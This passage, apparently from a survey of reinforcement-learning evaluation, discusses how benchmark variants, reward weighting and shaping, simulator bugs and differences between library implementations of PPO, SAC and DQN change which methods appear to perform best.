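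Hopper is a more natural test because two versions were already in wide use. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the version in OpenAI Gym with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the same physics engine, but the DeepMind robot has one more joint, its reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after it falls over. With 30 seeds per method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) and aligned latent models (ALM) matched or beat SAC in the Gym version. In the DeepMind version, SAC learned a little and the other two earned almost no reward.

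Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the rule about falling caused the difference, so they removed it from the Gym version. MBPO scored worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule can't explain most of the difference. The rule did matter for DIAYN, an algorithm that learns varied behaviours without any reward. Its inventors had shown it hopping in several ways in Gym. In the DeepMind version, where falling over has no consequence, it learned to lie in distinct poses.

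*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found the same pattern across 6 Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, which is stronger evidence than a result from a single robot. MBPO extends SAC by learning a model of the environment and training mostly on experience that the model generates. This helped consistently in Gym, but with the same hyperparameters it left the agent no better than an untrained one on 6 DeepMind tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had first checked that their reimplementation matched the original MBPO in Gym, so a bug in the new code is an unlikely cause. They tried several remedies and concluded that the gap was fundamental.

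In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, published a year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced MBPO's failure to two design choices. MBPO's model learns to predict the next state and the reward together, and on the failing tasks their scales differed so much that the model failed to learn the reward and predicted values near zero. As a result, no action appeared worthwhile in the synthetic data used to train the agent. The model also predicted changes in the state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions less certain. With both fixed, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. It also remained strong in Gym, where years of testing had not exposed these flaws.

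The Atari family is a fixed list of about 60 games, but many researchers run only some of them to save computation. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the games. Which algorithm did better depended on the subset.

Suppose, for illustration, that DQN beats Rainbow on only 10 of 60 games. If someone draws five games at random, DQN has about a 3 per cent chance of winning at least three of them. But there are 252 sets of five games on which DQN wins every one, so an author who picks games after seeing the scores can reverse a ranking that a random draw would rarely reverse.

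Choosing the subset beforehand removes that freedom. In 2023, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues published sets of five and ten games, selected statistically to preserve the ranking of methods on the full list. Castro recommends reporting results game by game, and tuning on one set of games and comparing methods on another, a practice that has become less common.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often cite a theorem to explain why no method wins everywhere. Take a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is a function f that gives each solution a cost, and there are |Y|^|X| such functions. A search algorithm repeatedly picks a solution it has not tried, using the costs it has seen so far. Let d be the sequence of costs after m picks. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two algorithms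 a₁ and a₂

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

with the sum over all possible functions. Any performance measure that depends only on the costs seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including random search. Taking this plain average amounts to assuming that all functions are equally likely.

With three solutions that each score 0 or 1, where 0 is better, there are eight possible objective functions. Whatever the first solution scores, each of the others scores 0 in half of the functions that remain. The first result therefore doesn't help an algorithm choose the next solution, and every algorithm finds a 0 within two picks on six of the eight functions.

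Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a tie on a smaller set of functions. When the functions are equally likely, all algorithms tie on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the costs among the solutions always produces another function in the set. For a traffic light, shuffling could make a green phase of 30 seconds excellent, 31 terrible and 32 excellent again. Igel and Toussaint argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that when functions have unequal probabilities, a tie requires every shuffled version of a function to be as likely as the original.

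The theorem therefore does not imply that all controllers are equally good over real junctions, or that a method that performs better than others at one junction must perform worse at another. It also does not explain MBPO's failure, since the repair brought large gains in one suite without a matching loss in the other. The theorem does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent observes states and rewards throughout an episode, not just one objective value per policy.

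The No Free Lunch theorems rule out inferring from a few test problems that a method is generally better, without assuming something about how those problems relate to the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasises the problem with claims for an algorithm that don't state the distribution of problems. For someone choosing test instances, the lesson is to name the distribution the claim is about and draw from it. Variety for its own sake doesn't help, because instances from outside that distribution give little evidence about performance within it.

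### When the family is too large to test

Training four learned controllers at 164 junctions takes 656 runs with one seed each, or 3,280 with five, before any tuning. Many researchers don't have the computing budget for that. Faster code helps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that one of their experiments would have taken over 100 days on a graphics processor with the original MBPO program, while their reimplementation needed about four. A more general solution is to test a sample of the problem instances.

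Jayawardana and colleagues tried three ways of sampling instances. The first draws instances at random according to their weights and allows repeats. The second forbids repeats and then weights each drawn instance by its importance. The third groups similar instances into clusters, tests one from each cluster and gives it the cluster's total weight. Clustering was usually the most accurate, but for traffic it became reasonably reliable only when the sample included about half of the junctions.

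The second way did badly on traffic and much better on the pendulum, cartpole and HalfCheetah families, probably because it counts each instance's importance twice, once when drawing instances and again when averaging their scores. This does no harm when the weights are equal, as they are in those three families. On the three invented junctions above, drawing two junctions this way gives method A an average estimate of 1.064, when its true score is 1.04.

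A comparison needs more problem instances when the methods are closer in performance. Suppose the difference between two methods' scores varies from junction to junction with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average difference over n independently drawn junctions is then 0.6/√n. If the true difference is 0.5, six junctions give a standard error about half that size. If the true difference is 0.1, the same ratio takes 144 junctions. A small sample can detect a gap as large as IPPO's, but it can't rank methods that are nearly tied.

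Within a fixed budget, adding instances is usually better than adding seeds. Suppose scores also vary between seeds at the same junction, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then one run at each of 160 junctions gives a standard error of about 0.05, while ten runs at each of 16 junctions give 0.15. However, one run per junction gives a poor estimate of the score at any particular junction.

A sample can also miss rare failures. If a controller breaks down at 2 per cent of junctions, a random sample of 20 will include none of those junctions about two times in three. Neither the average nor a full plot of the scores would then show the problem. A city that plans to install the controller everywhere needs either a far larger sample or a search for the junctions where it fails.

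## Different reward functions and faulty simulators

Two papers can test at the same junctions with the same traffic and still score the results differently. In an invented example, policy A serves 95 of 100 requests with a mean delay of 12 seconds, and policy B serves 90 with a mean delay of 6 seconds. The reward is the number served minus w times the mean delay in seconds.

| | Served | Mean delay | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 1 |
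|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 12 s | 89 | 83 |
| Policy B | 90 | 6 s | 87 | 84 |

A wins with the smaller weight and B with the larger one. Their rewards are 95 − 12w and 90 − 6w, which are equal at w = 5/6. An author who omits the weight has not said which problem the method solves. The author also needs to state the unit of delay, because if it is minutes, the ranking flips at w = 50 and A wins with both weights in the table.

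The example also shows why returns under different rewards can't be compared directly. B's 84 is lower than A's 89, but the two numbers come from different formulas, and B is the better policy under the formula that produced the 84. Authors can avoid much of this problem by reporting the number served and the delay separately, so readers can apply their own weights. A policy that serves more requests with less delay scores higher at every positive weight.

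### Training reward and evaluation metric

Researchers judge a finished policy by an evaluation metric, but the agent may learn from a different training reward, such as the clipped rewards in Atari. Researchers often separate the two because the metric gives too little feedback. A delivery robot rewarded only when the parcel arrives would learn nothing until it succeeded by accident, so its designers add rewards for promising behaviour along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

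Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found reward shaping in 13. Some of the rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, others to avoid changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but penalising lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver. Such a reward may speed up learning while making the best policy worse, and a researcher who looks only at the training return will notice only the improvement. Knox and colleagues advise authors to define the true reward separately from the shaped one and report the return under each.

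Two methods judged by the same metric may use different training rewards, and each reward then counts as part of its method. Requiring them to share a training reward as well can favour one of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. They ranked up to 5,196 training rewards by how well the resulting agents did on the metric. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, they got a largely unrelated ranking.

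A training reward tuned with one algorithm can therefore handicap another. Such tuning is common. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In a separate experiment, 30 practitioners each designed a reward function for the grid world, and 68 per cent overfitted it to their own algorithm or hyperparameters. For more than half, the optimal policy under their reward function did not do what they intended. That is a poor result on such a simple task, but the experiment didn't measure how large the effect is in bigger problems.

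### Which changes keep a ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking of learning methods may still change, because larger rewards cause larger updates at a given learning rate, and some programs rescale rewards while others don't.

Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length, but can change it if lengths differ. Suppose policy C finishes in 20 steps with a return of 10, and policy D takes 100 steps and gets 15. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward reduces C's return to 8 and D's to 5, so C ranks higher. The ranking changes once the penalty exceeds 0.0625 per step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks in which every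 step earns the same reward. The best policy makes the episode last as long as possible if that reward is positive, and ends it as soon as possible if it is negative.

Shaping also adds to the reward, by an amount that varies from one transition to the next. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, shows how an addition can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal a few moves away. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 from every round trip and does better by going back and forth for ever than by finishing. Jette Randløv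 and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated rider for approaching the goal without penalising it for moving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

The safe method is to give each state s a potential, Φ(s), and add to the reward for each transition

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, let the potential rise by 3 with each move forward, and take γ = 1. A forward move earns 2 as before, but a backward move now costs 4. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did without shaping. Over a whole episode of T steps, nearly all the additions cancel:

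Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying by a positive constant, no other kind of change is safe in every MDP.

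Despite this guarantee, shaped returns are not comparable between papers, because researchers who choose different potentials get different values of −Φ(s₀), and so different scores for the same policy. The proof also concerns discounted returns, while researchers often report undiscounted ones. If γ = 0.99 and the potential is 50 in every state except the end, where it is 0, every step but the last adds 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Shaping then lowers the undiscounted return by 0.5 for each extra step, which would put policy C ahead of policy D. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends evaluating agents by the task's own reward throughout training and reporting the shaped return separately.

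The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the best policy quickly. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which is arguably the best guidance available. The agent learned fast when its predictions started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. If two methods start from different predictions, the same safe shaping may help one and not the other, and change which is ahead when training stops.

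### What a shared reward function settles

Running all methods with one reward function and scoring them by one metric removes the ambiguity about w. It shows which method did better on that objective, subject to the usual differences in code, tuning and chance, but it doesn't show that a rival designed for another objective is a worse method. Suppose policy B comes from a method designed to reduce delay, with w = 1. Someone who compares the two policies at w = 0.5 will correctly report that B lost by 87 to 89, but B is still the better policy at w = 1.

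Retraining the baseline with w = 0.5 is fairer because the method can then optimise for the new objective, but its inputs and hyperparameters may still suit the old one. Some baselines can't be retrained at all. For example, a hand-written rule that sends every request to the nearest server has a fixed objective.

Running both methods under both rewards is more informative. If the new method wins under both, the choice of reward doesn't explain its success. If each method wins under its own reward, both papers may be right about their own problems, and the reader has to decide which reward matters.

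### Five defects in a charging benchmark

Bugs can make agents train on different reward functions even when the paper gives only one. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent assigns simulated electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier, Morocco. The five agents included DQN, its variant double DQN, and tabular Q-learning, which keeps its predictions in a table instead of a neural network. They found five defects that had not crashed the program or raised an error.

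One defect nearly removed the detour term from the reward that the two neural-network agents received at the end of charging. The program calculated this term by dividing a car's driving distance by 10,000. It used the distance in metres for the tabular agent, but for the neural-network agents it used a distance already scaled to between 0 and 1. In Rabat, a drive of 5,000 metres would count as 0.5 for the tabular agent and about 0.00008 for the others, while the other terms in the reward had weights between 1.5 and 5. Rewards during the drive used metres and were unaffected.

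Another defect spoiled a comparison between an old reward function and a revised one. The revision limited rewards to between −2 and 1, but the program also applied this limit to the old function.

The program also counted rejected cars wrongly. If a car couldn't get a place at a station, the program tried again every simulated second and recorded each failure as a new rejection. For DQN in Rabat's evening traffic, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode when only 75 cars had set out, so the count was inflated at least 125 times. For the four agents other than the random baseline, average inflation was 94 to 103 times in Rabat and 9 to 13 times in Tangier. Dividing by a constant would not correct the counts, because each rejected car added to the total for as long as it remained without a place. Each false rejection also went into the agent's stored experience with a negative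 reward, so the bug could affect learning as well as the reported score.

The remaining defects that did not depend on the reward function concerned the agents' inputs and the random numbers. According to the documentation, the neural networks received 17 inputs, including four about the power of the stations, but the program supplied only the other 13. Moumni and colleagues trained networks with each set of inputs and compared their choices in 499 recorded situations. The choices differed about 16 per cent of the time, but across seven seeds there was no statistically significant difference in waiting time, completed charges, energy delivered or cars served.

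Using the same seed did not give different agents the same station breakdowns, because the breakdowns and the agents' own random choices drew on the same random-number generator. DQN took up to 64 random numbers per learning step, while the random baseline took one, so the breakdowns soon diverged. Giving the environment its own generator fixes this.

Moumni and colleagues then tested whether the shared generator had distorted an earlier ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. It had compared two versions of DQN's reward function and found no significant difference. They did 56 new runs across two traffic scenarios, both reward versions, and shared and separate generators, with seven seeds for each combination. The sequence of breakdowns and repairs differed in all 28 pairs of runs, but correcting the generator did not change the ablation's conclusion.

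That is weak reassurance, because the test could not have found a significant difference with so few pairs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance is at work. With seven pairs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. After correcting for eight comparisons, Moumni and colleagues needed a value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The uncorrected results are a little more informative, since the smallest p-value was 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

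Moumni and colleagues don't estimate how common such defects are, which would take more than one project. They found five more while preparing new runs of the same benchmark, and they found two of those by using a checklist based on the original five.

### Bugs in robot benchmarks

Widely used benchmarks also have bugs. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven simulated benchmarks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They became suspicious because some methods for speeding up these models had higher success rates than the original models, even though the methods only approximate the originals' calculations. The audit, published in September, found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations.

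Seven of the bugs made it hard to give two methods the same test. In RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the seed fixed the scene but not the choice of instruction, so two runs with the same seed could have different instructions. The position of clutter on the table also depended on how many episodes the program had already run. Another benchmark, VLABench, never passed the requested seed to its scene-building code. In RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, reloading a saved success could produce a failure because the program checked the restored objects against targets from a different scene.

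Other bugs affected the instructions or the rules for success. RoboTwin's shoe task instructed the robot to put a shoe on a mat, but the program also required the toe to point in a particular direction. In LIBERO-PRO, the instruction could be to turn on a stove when success meant turning it off. The same faulty rules applied to all methods in these tasks, but did not always lower their scores by the same amount.

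The table gives success rates, in per cent, before and after some of the corrections. DP-Cache-Fast is an accelerated version of the original model.

| Task | Correction | Original model | DP-Cache-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe | Accept either toe direction | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 |
| LIBERO-PRO, Spatial-Task | Use the right instruction | 0.4 → 53.2 | 0.4 → 52.8 |
| LIBERO-PRO, Goal-Language | Use the right instruction | 97.2 → 96.4 | 98.4 → 96.6 |
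| Place a fan | Fan weighs 600 g, not 10 g | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | Hammer weighs 600 g, not 1 g | 79 → 27 | 87 → 19 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the original model moved from last to first on Spatial-Task. Its score improved greatly, but the change in rank means little because the four methods were practically tied both times, scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 before the repair and between 52.2 and 53.2 after it. The shoe result is also uncertain. If each rate came from 100 attempts, its standard error would be between 4 and 5 points, about as large as the leads in question.

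The fan is better evidence, because DP-Cache-Fast's 21-point lead is hard to attribute to chance and became a 5-point deficit when the fan had a realistic weight. Some of the same researchers had developed DP-Cache, so they had no obvious interest in making it look worse. However, they began their search with tasks on which accelerated methods did surprisingly well, so the typical effect of a benchmark bug is probably smaller than these examples suggest.

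Correcting the fan's weight changes the dynamics of the MDP, so success rates from before and after the correction measure performance on different problems. Software updates can also change the problem unintentionally. LIBERO did not specify which version of its physics engine, MuJoCo, to use, and different versions produced different camera images. On one task, switching from version 3.8.1 to 3.3.2 raised the same model's success rate from 62 to 88 per cent.

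## Same algorithm name, different code

Many different programs can share one algorithm's name. A paper describes its algorithm with equations and perhaps some pseudocode, and whoever implements it has to settle many details that the paper leaves out. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track, covers details that are easy to miss when implementing PPO from its paper. It opens with an imaginary student, Jon, who reads the paper, finds it "pretty straightforward" and soon has his own version balancing a pole on a cart.

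### What the PPO paper left out

TRPO solves a constrained problem to get from its current policy πₖ to a new policy π. PPO instead tries to maximise

E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ], where ρ = π(a|s) / πₖ(a|s)

A is the advantage, as in TRPO, and "clip" moves any ρ outside the range to the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rising once a good action becomes 20 per cent more probable. Researchers generally credited this clipping with PPO's improvement over TRPO.

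Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's PPO code. They found nine additions in the code that the paper omits or barely mentions. Several concern the value network, which predicts the return from each state and helps estimate the advantage A.

| Addition | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the value network's predictions move in an update |
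| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
| Initial weights | Uses orthogonal weights, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards to a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1 |
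| Observation clipping | Cuts observations to a range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Activation function | Uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the overall size of the gradient to 0.5 |

None of these additions is specific to PPO. A programmer could add most of them to TRPO, but the TRPO code that researchers used as a baseline lacked them, so the usual comparison changed both the algorithm and the additions. To separate the two effects, Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination (a factorial design), including PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each score.

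| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the usual comparison is between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 470 points. The additions raise TRPO's score by 423 points and PPO's by 371, an average of 397. Switching from TRPO to PPO adds 99 points without the additions and 47 with them, an average of 73. By these averages, the additions account for about 84 per cent of PPO's lead. On Walker2d, a flat two-legged walker, they account for 81 per cent. On Humanoid, PPO leads TRPO by 88 points when neither has the additions and trails by 224 when both do.

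The design isn't perfectly balanced, because PPO's additions came straight from OpenAI's code, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination for TRPO and also let its limit δ change during training. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from that extra tuning. But their main finding doesn't depend on the modified TRPO, because removing the additions from PPO eliminates more than half of its lead over plain TRPO on all three tasks.

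On Humanoid, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO don't overlap, with or without the additions. Engstrom and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are fixed.

They then removed the clipping from PPO and kept a set of additions, which they again chose by search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as indistinguishable from full PPO. This is roughly true on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the score fell by 13 per cent, from 3,292 to 2,867.

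Clipping also does not guarantee that ρ stays within the limit. When an update begins, π and πₖ are the same policy, so every ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can move ρ past the limit, and the clipped objective then does nothing to bring it back. Engstrom and colleagues measured ratios well beyond the limit during training. How far the policy moves therefore depends partly on the learning rate and other details of the program.

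### DQN, PPO and SAC in several libraries

Many researchers take their algorithms from a library instead of writing them. Stable-Baselines3 offers ready-made algorithms, CleanRL puts each algorithm in a single file, Tianshou supplies parts to combine, and RLlib is for large-scale training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them as reference implementations but warns against treating them as black boxes. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 checked their algorithms against other codebases and wrote automated tests that cover 95 per cent of the code, according to the library's own paper, *Stable-Baselines3*. Such tests can confirm that a function does what its author intended, but another library's author may have intended the same algorithm to work differently.

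*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot study of five DQN implementations on three Atari games. All five used the same hyperparameters, yet most did worse than the version in Dopamine, which DQN's inventors had endorsed as accurate. Hundal and colleagues read the code and found two differences between Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3.

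DQN implementations differ in how they fill in missing frames. DQN takes a stack of four images as input, but at the start of an episode there is only one. Stable-Baselines3 fills the gaps with copies of that image, so the agent sees a motionless scene, while Dopamine fills them with zeros, so the agent sees blank images followed by the game.

The other difference concerns exploration. DQN starts by choosing most actions at random and gradually lowers the probability of doing so. Stable-Baselines3 starts lowering it immediately, while Dopamine starts later. Suppose two papers report that the probability falls from 1 to 0.1 over 100,000 steps, but one program starts lowering it at step 0 and the other at step 50,000. At step 100,000, the first agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent. Hundal and colleagues suspect that the difference in timing explains why one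 learning curve is steeper than the other, though they didn't test it separately.

The master's thesis *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025, Leiden University) compares Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and a third library, TorchRL, in more detail. It covers PPO, SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. These are some of the differences in the libraries' code and default settings.

| Detail | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
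|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: actions beyond the allowed range | Cut to the limit | Cut to the limit | Squashed with tanh |
| PPO: normalises observations and rewards | No | Yes | No |
| PPO: time limit interrupts an episode | Adds predicted future return | Treats it as a real ending | Adds predicted future return |
| PPO: value clipping | Off | On | Off |
| TD3: units in the hidden layers | 400 and 300 | 256 and 256 | 256 and 256 |
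| SAC: steps before learning starts | 100 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The method used to keep actions within their limits affects even actions that are already inside them. If the limits are −1 and 1 and the policy outputs 0.5, clipping leaves it at 0.5, but tanh changes it to 0.46.

Similar settings can mean different things in different libraries, so copying the values across may not give the same hyperparameters. When PPO's experience is divided into batches, Stable-Baselines3 users set the size of each batch, while CleanRL users set the number of batches. With 2,048 steps of experience, entering 32 in both gives 64 batches of 32 steps in Stable-Baselines3 and 32 batches of 64 steps in CleanRL. For SAC on four copies of the environment, a setting of one million steps means one million in total in Stable-Baselines3 but four million in CleanRL.

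Similar details matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) went through OpenAI's 2019 code for this method and found important details that others often overlook.

### Differential testing

Differential testing can show whether differences in code affect scores. Normally, a tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job and compares the outputs. A mismatch shows that the programs behave differently, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. In reinforcement learning, however, even one program gives different outputs when the seed changes, so Hundal and colleagues compared sets of PPO runs from OpenAI Baselines (the original version), Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou.

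1. Fix the input. They entered nearly the same hyperparameters as in the PPO paper into every library.
2. Run each program several times. Five runs per library on each of 56 Atari games made 1,400 runs, which took about 10,000 hours on graphics processors.
3. Put the scores on one scale. They averaged the last 100 episodes of each run and calculated (score − random play) / (human play − random play). A result above 1 counts as superhuman.
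4. Estimate the uncertainty. A stratified bootstrap draws five runs with replacement from each game's five, calculates a summary over all the games, and repeats this many times. The spread of the summaries gives a confidence interval.
5. Compare the programs in pairs. On one game, five runs of X and five of Y make 25 pairs. If X wins 20 of them, its probability of improvement on that game is 0.8. Hundal and colleagues averaged this over the games and called X better if the average was above 0.5, the interval excluded 0.5, and the interval's upper end was above 0.75.
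6. Look for the cause. They removed a suspicious difference between the programs, ran them again and checked whether the gap closed.

Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL achieved superhuman scores in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15 per cent. This gap is too large to be chance, but differences in the libraries' PPO code may not be the cause. Tianshou's developers traced its poor result to a misleading code example in its repository, and Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have configured RLlib wrongly. The result is still worrying for anyone who takes baselines from a library, because Hundal and colleagues were careful users who followed the libraries' own examples.

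None of the three stronger programs was better than the others over all the games, but their average scores differed significantly in nine games, four of which are shown in the table. For the last column, Hundal and colleagues limited Baselines to 108,000 frames per episode (30 minutes of play), the limit the other two programs already had.

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the limit |
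|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The limit on episode length removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. This limit is part of the problem formulation rather than of PPO, so the only cause that Hundal and colleagues confirmed by experiment was a difference in the problem being solved. They also found that the programs clipped gradients differently and that only Baselines averaged them across processes, but the gaps remained when they switched off either operation. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later suggested time limits and value clipping as possible causes of the other six differences.

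Some of those six may be due to chance. With 56 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would be significant even if the programs were identical. Dividing the threshold by 56 to correct for this leaves four of the original nine games significant, and only Chopper Command once Baselines has the limit. But this stricter test can miss real differences, particularly with five runs per program. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran PPO 100 times per task and found that scores on some tasks clustered around two separate values, and five runs are too few to estimate a distribution like that well.

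### Treating libraries as interchangeable

To find out whether researchers assume that libraries are interchangeable, Hundal and colleagues searched the 5,449 papers accepted at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2023. They looked for "reinforcement learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. Sixteen papers either used a version of an algorithm other than the original or switched between versions. Seven more papers from other conferences brought the total to 23.

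The 23 papers show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or how often it does harm. If a researcher adds a new idea to Stable-Baselines3's SAC and compares it with the unmodified SAC from the same library, the two share a codebase, so it hardly matters who wrote it. It matters more when the two sides use different implementations. In one of the 23 papers, Raghunath and colleagues compared a single-agent system with a multi-agent one, using a different version of SAC for each. The results were so close that a change of version could have reversed them.

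Hundal and colleagues then repeated part of the 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which had recommended hyperparameters for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3. They kept the same task, HalfCheetah, but used the Stable-Baselines3 implementation of DDPG.

| Hyperparameter | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the hidden layers | 400 and 300 | Tied with 100 and 100 |
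| Reward scale | 1 | All three values tied |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 best |

They describe two of the three outcomes as "flipped", but in both cases the value that had performed best was still tied for best. With five runs per value, a tie may also hide a real difference. They compared their runs with the published curves instead of rerunning the 2017 code, so the simulator version could have contributed as well. The experiment shows that advice on hyperparameters may not carry over to another library, but it is weaker evidence that changing the library alone reverses conclusions.

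### Whether rankings survive a change of library

Janssens tested rankings directly by running PPO, TD3 and SAC from all three libraries on eight simulated robot tasks. Each combination was run with four sets of hyperparameters (the original papers' and each library's defaults) and five seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs. When the libraries shared a set of hyperparameters, the three algorithms mostly kept their order, although the gaps between them varied. When each library used its own defaults, the order arguably changed in half of the comparisons.

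This is moderately encouraging for comparisons in a shared setting. However, Janssens judged the rankings from charts. The three algorithms also often perform very differently, so their order is fairly hard to change. A new method's 3 per cent lead would be much easier to reverse.

Janssens also compared the libraries' scores with those in the original papers. About 39 per cent of the results were statistically similar, 31 per cent were worse and 30 per cent were better. The thesis concludes that the libraries can mostly match the originals, which fits these figures only if a better score counts as a match. The original papers used older versions of the tasks, so the mismatches don't all come from the libraries.

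Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, report much larger gaps between programs. Their system uses a language model to rewrite parts of a learning algorithm, tests the new versions and keeps the best. They started the SAC search from both their own program and CleanRL's respected open-source one, with the same network size and hyperparameters. Before any search, their program scored 5,094 on HalfCheetah and CleanRL's scored 11,002.

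Over nine tasks, the average gap between the two starting programs was 23.4 per cent of the open-source program's score. After the search it was 13.1 per cent. The gap narrowed on seven tasks, and the side that started ahead finished ahead on six. Automated search therefore only partly made up for a weak implementation.

The choice of starting code has a more striking effect on how large an improvement appears. On HalfCheetah, the search raised the score of Li and colleagues' own program by 78 per cent, to 9,054, which was still well below the score of CleanRL's SAC before any search. It raised CleanRL's score by only 0.6 per cent. Across the nine tasks, the median gain was 20 per cent from their own program and 2.6 per cent from the open-source ones. Each score comes from three seeds, so the individual figures are rough, and six of the nine open-source gains are smaller than the combined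 spread between seeds. But if Li and colleagues had reported only the gains over their own program, readers would have greatly overestimated how much the search improves a good version of SAC.

### Equations or program?

When a paper reports that a new method beats PPO, "PPO" can mean the equations or a particular program. According to the documentation of the DI-engine library, the standard implementation contains many additions that are not in the original PPO paper. In practice, the name usually means the equations plus some additions, which differ between libraries.

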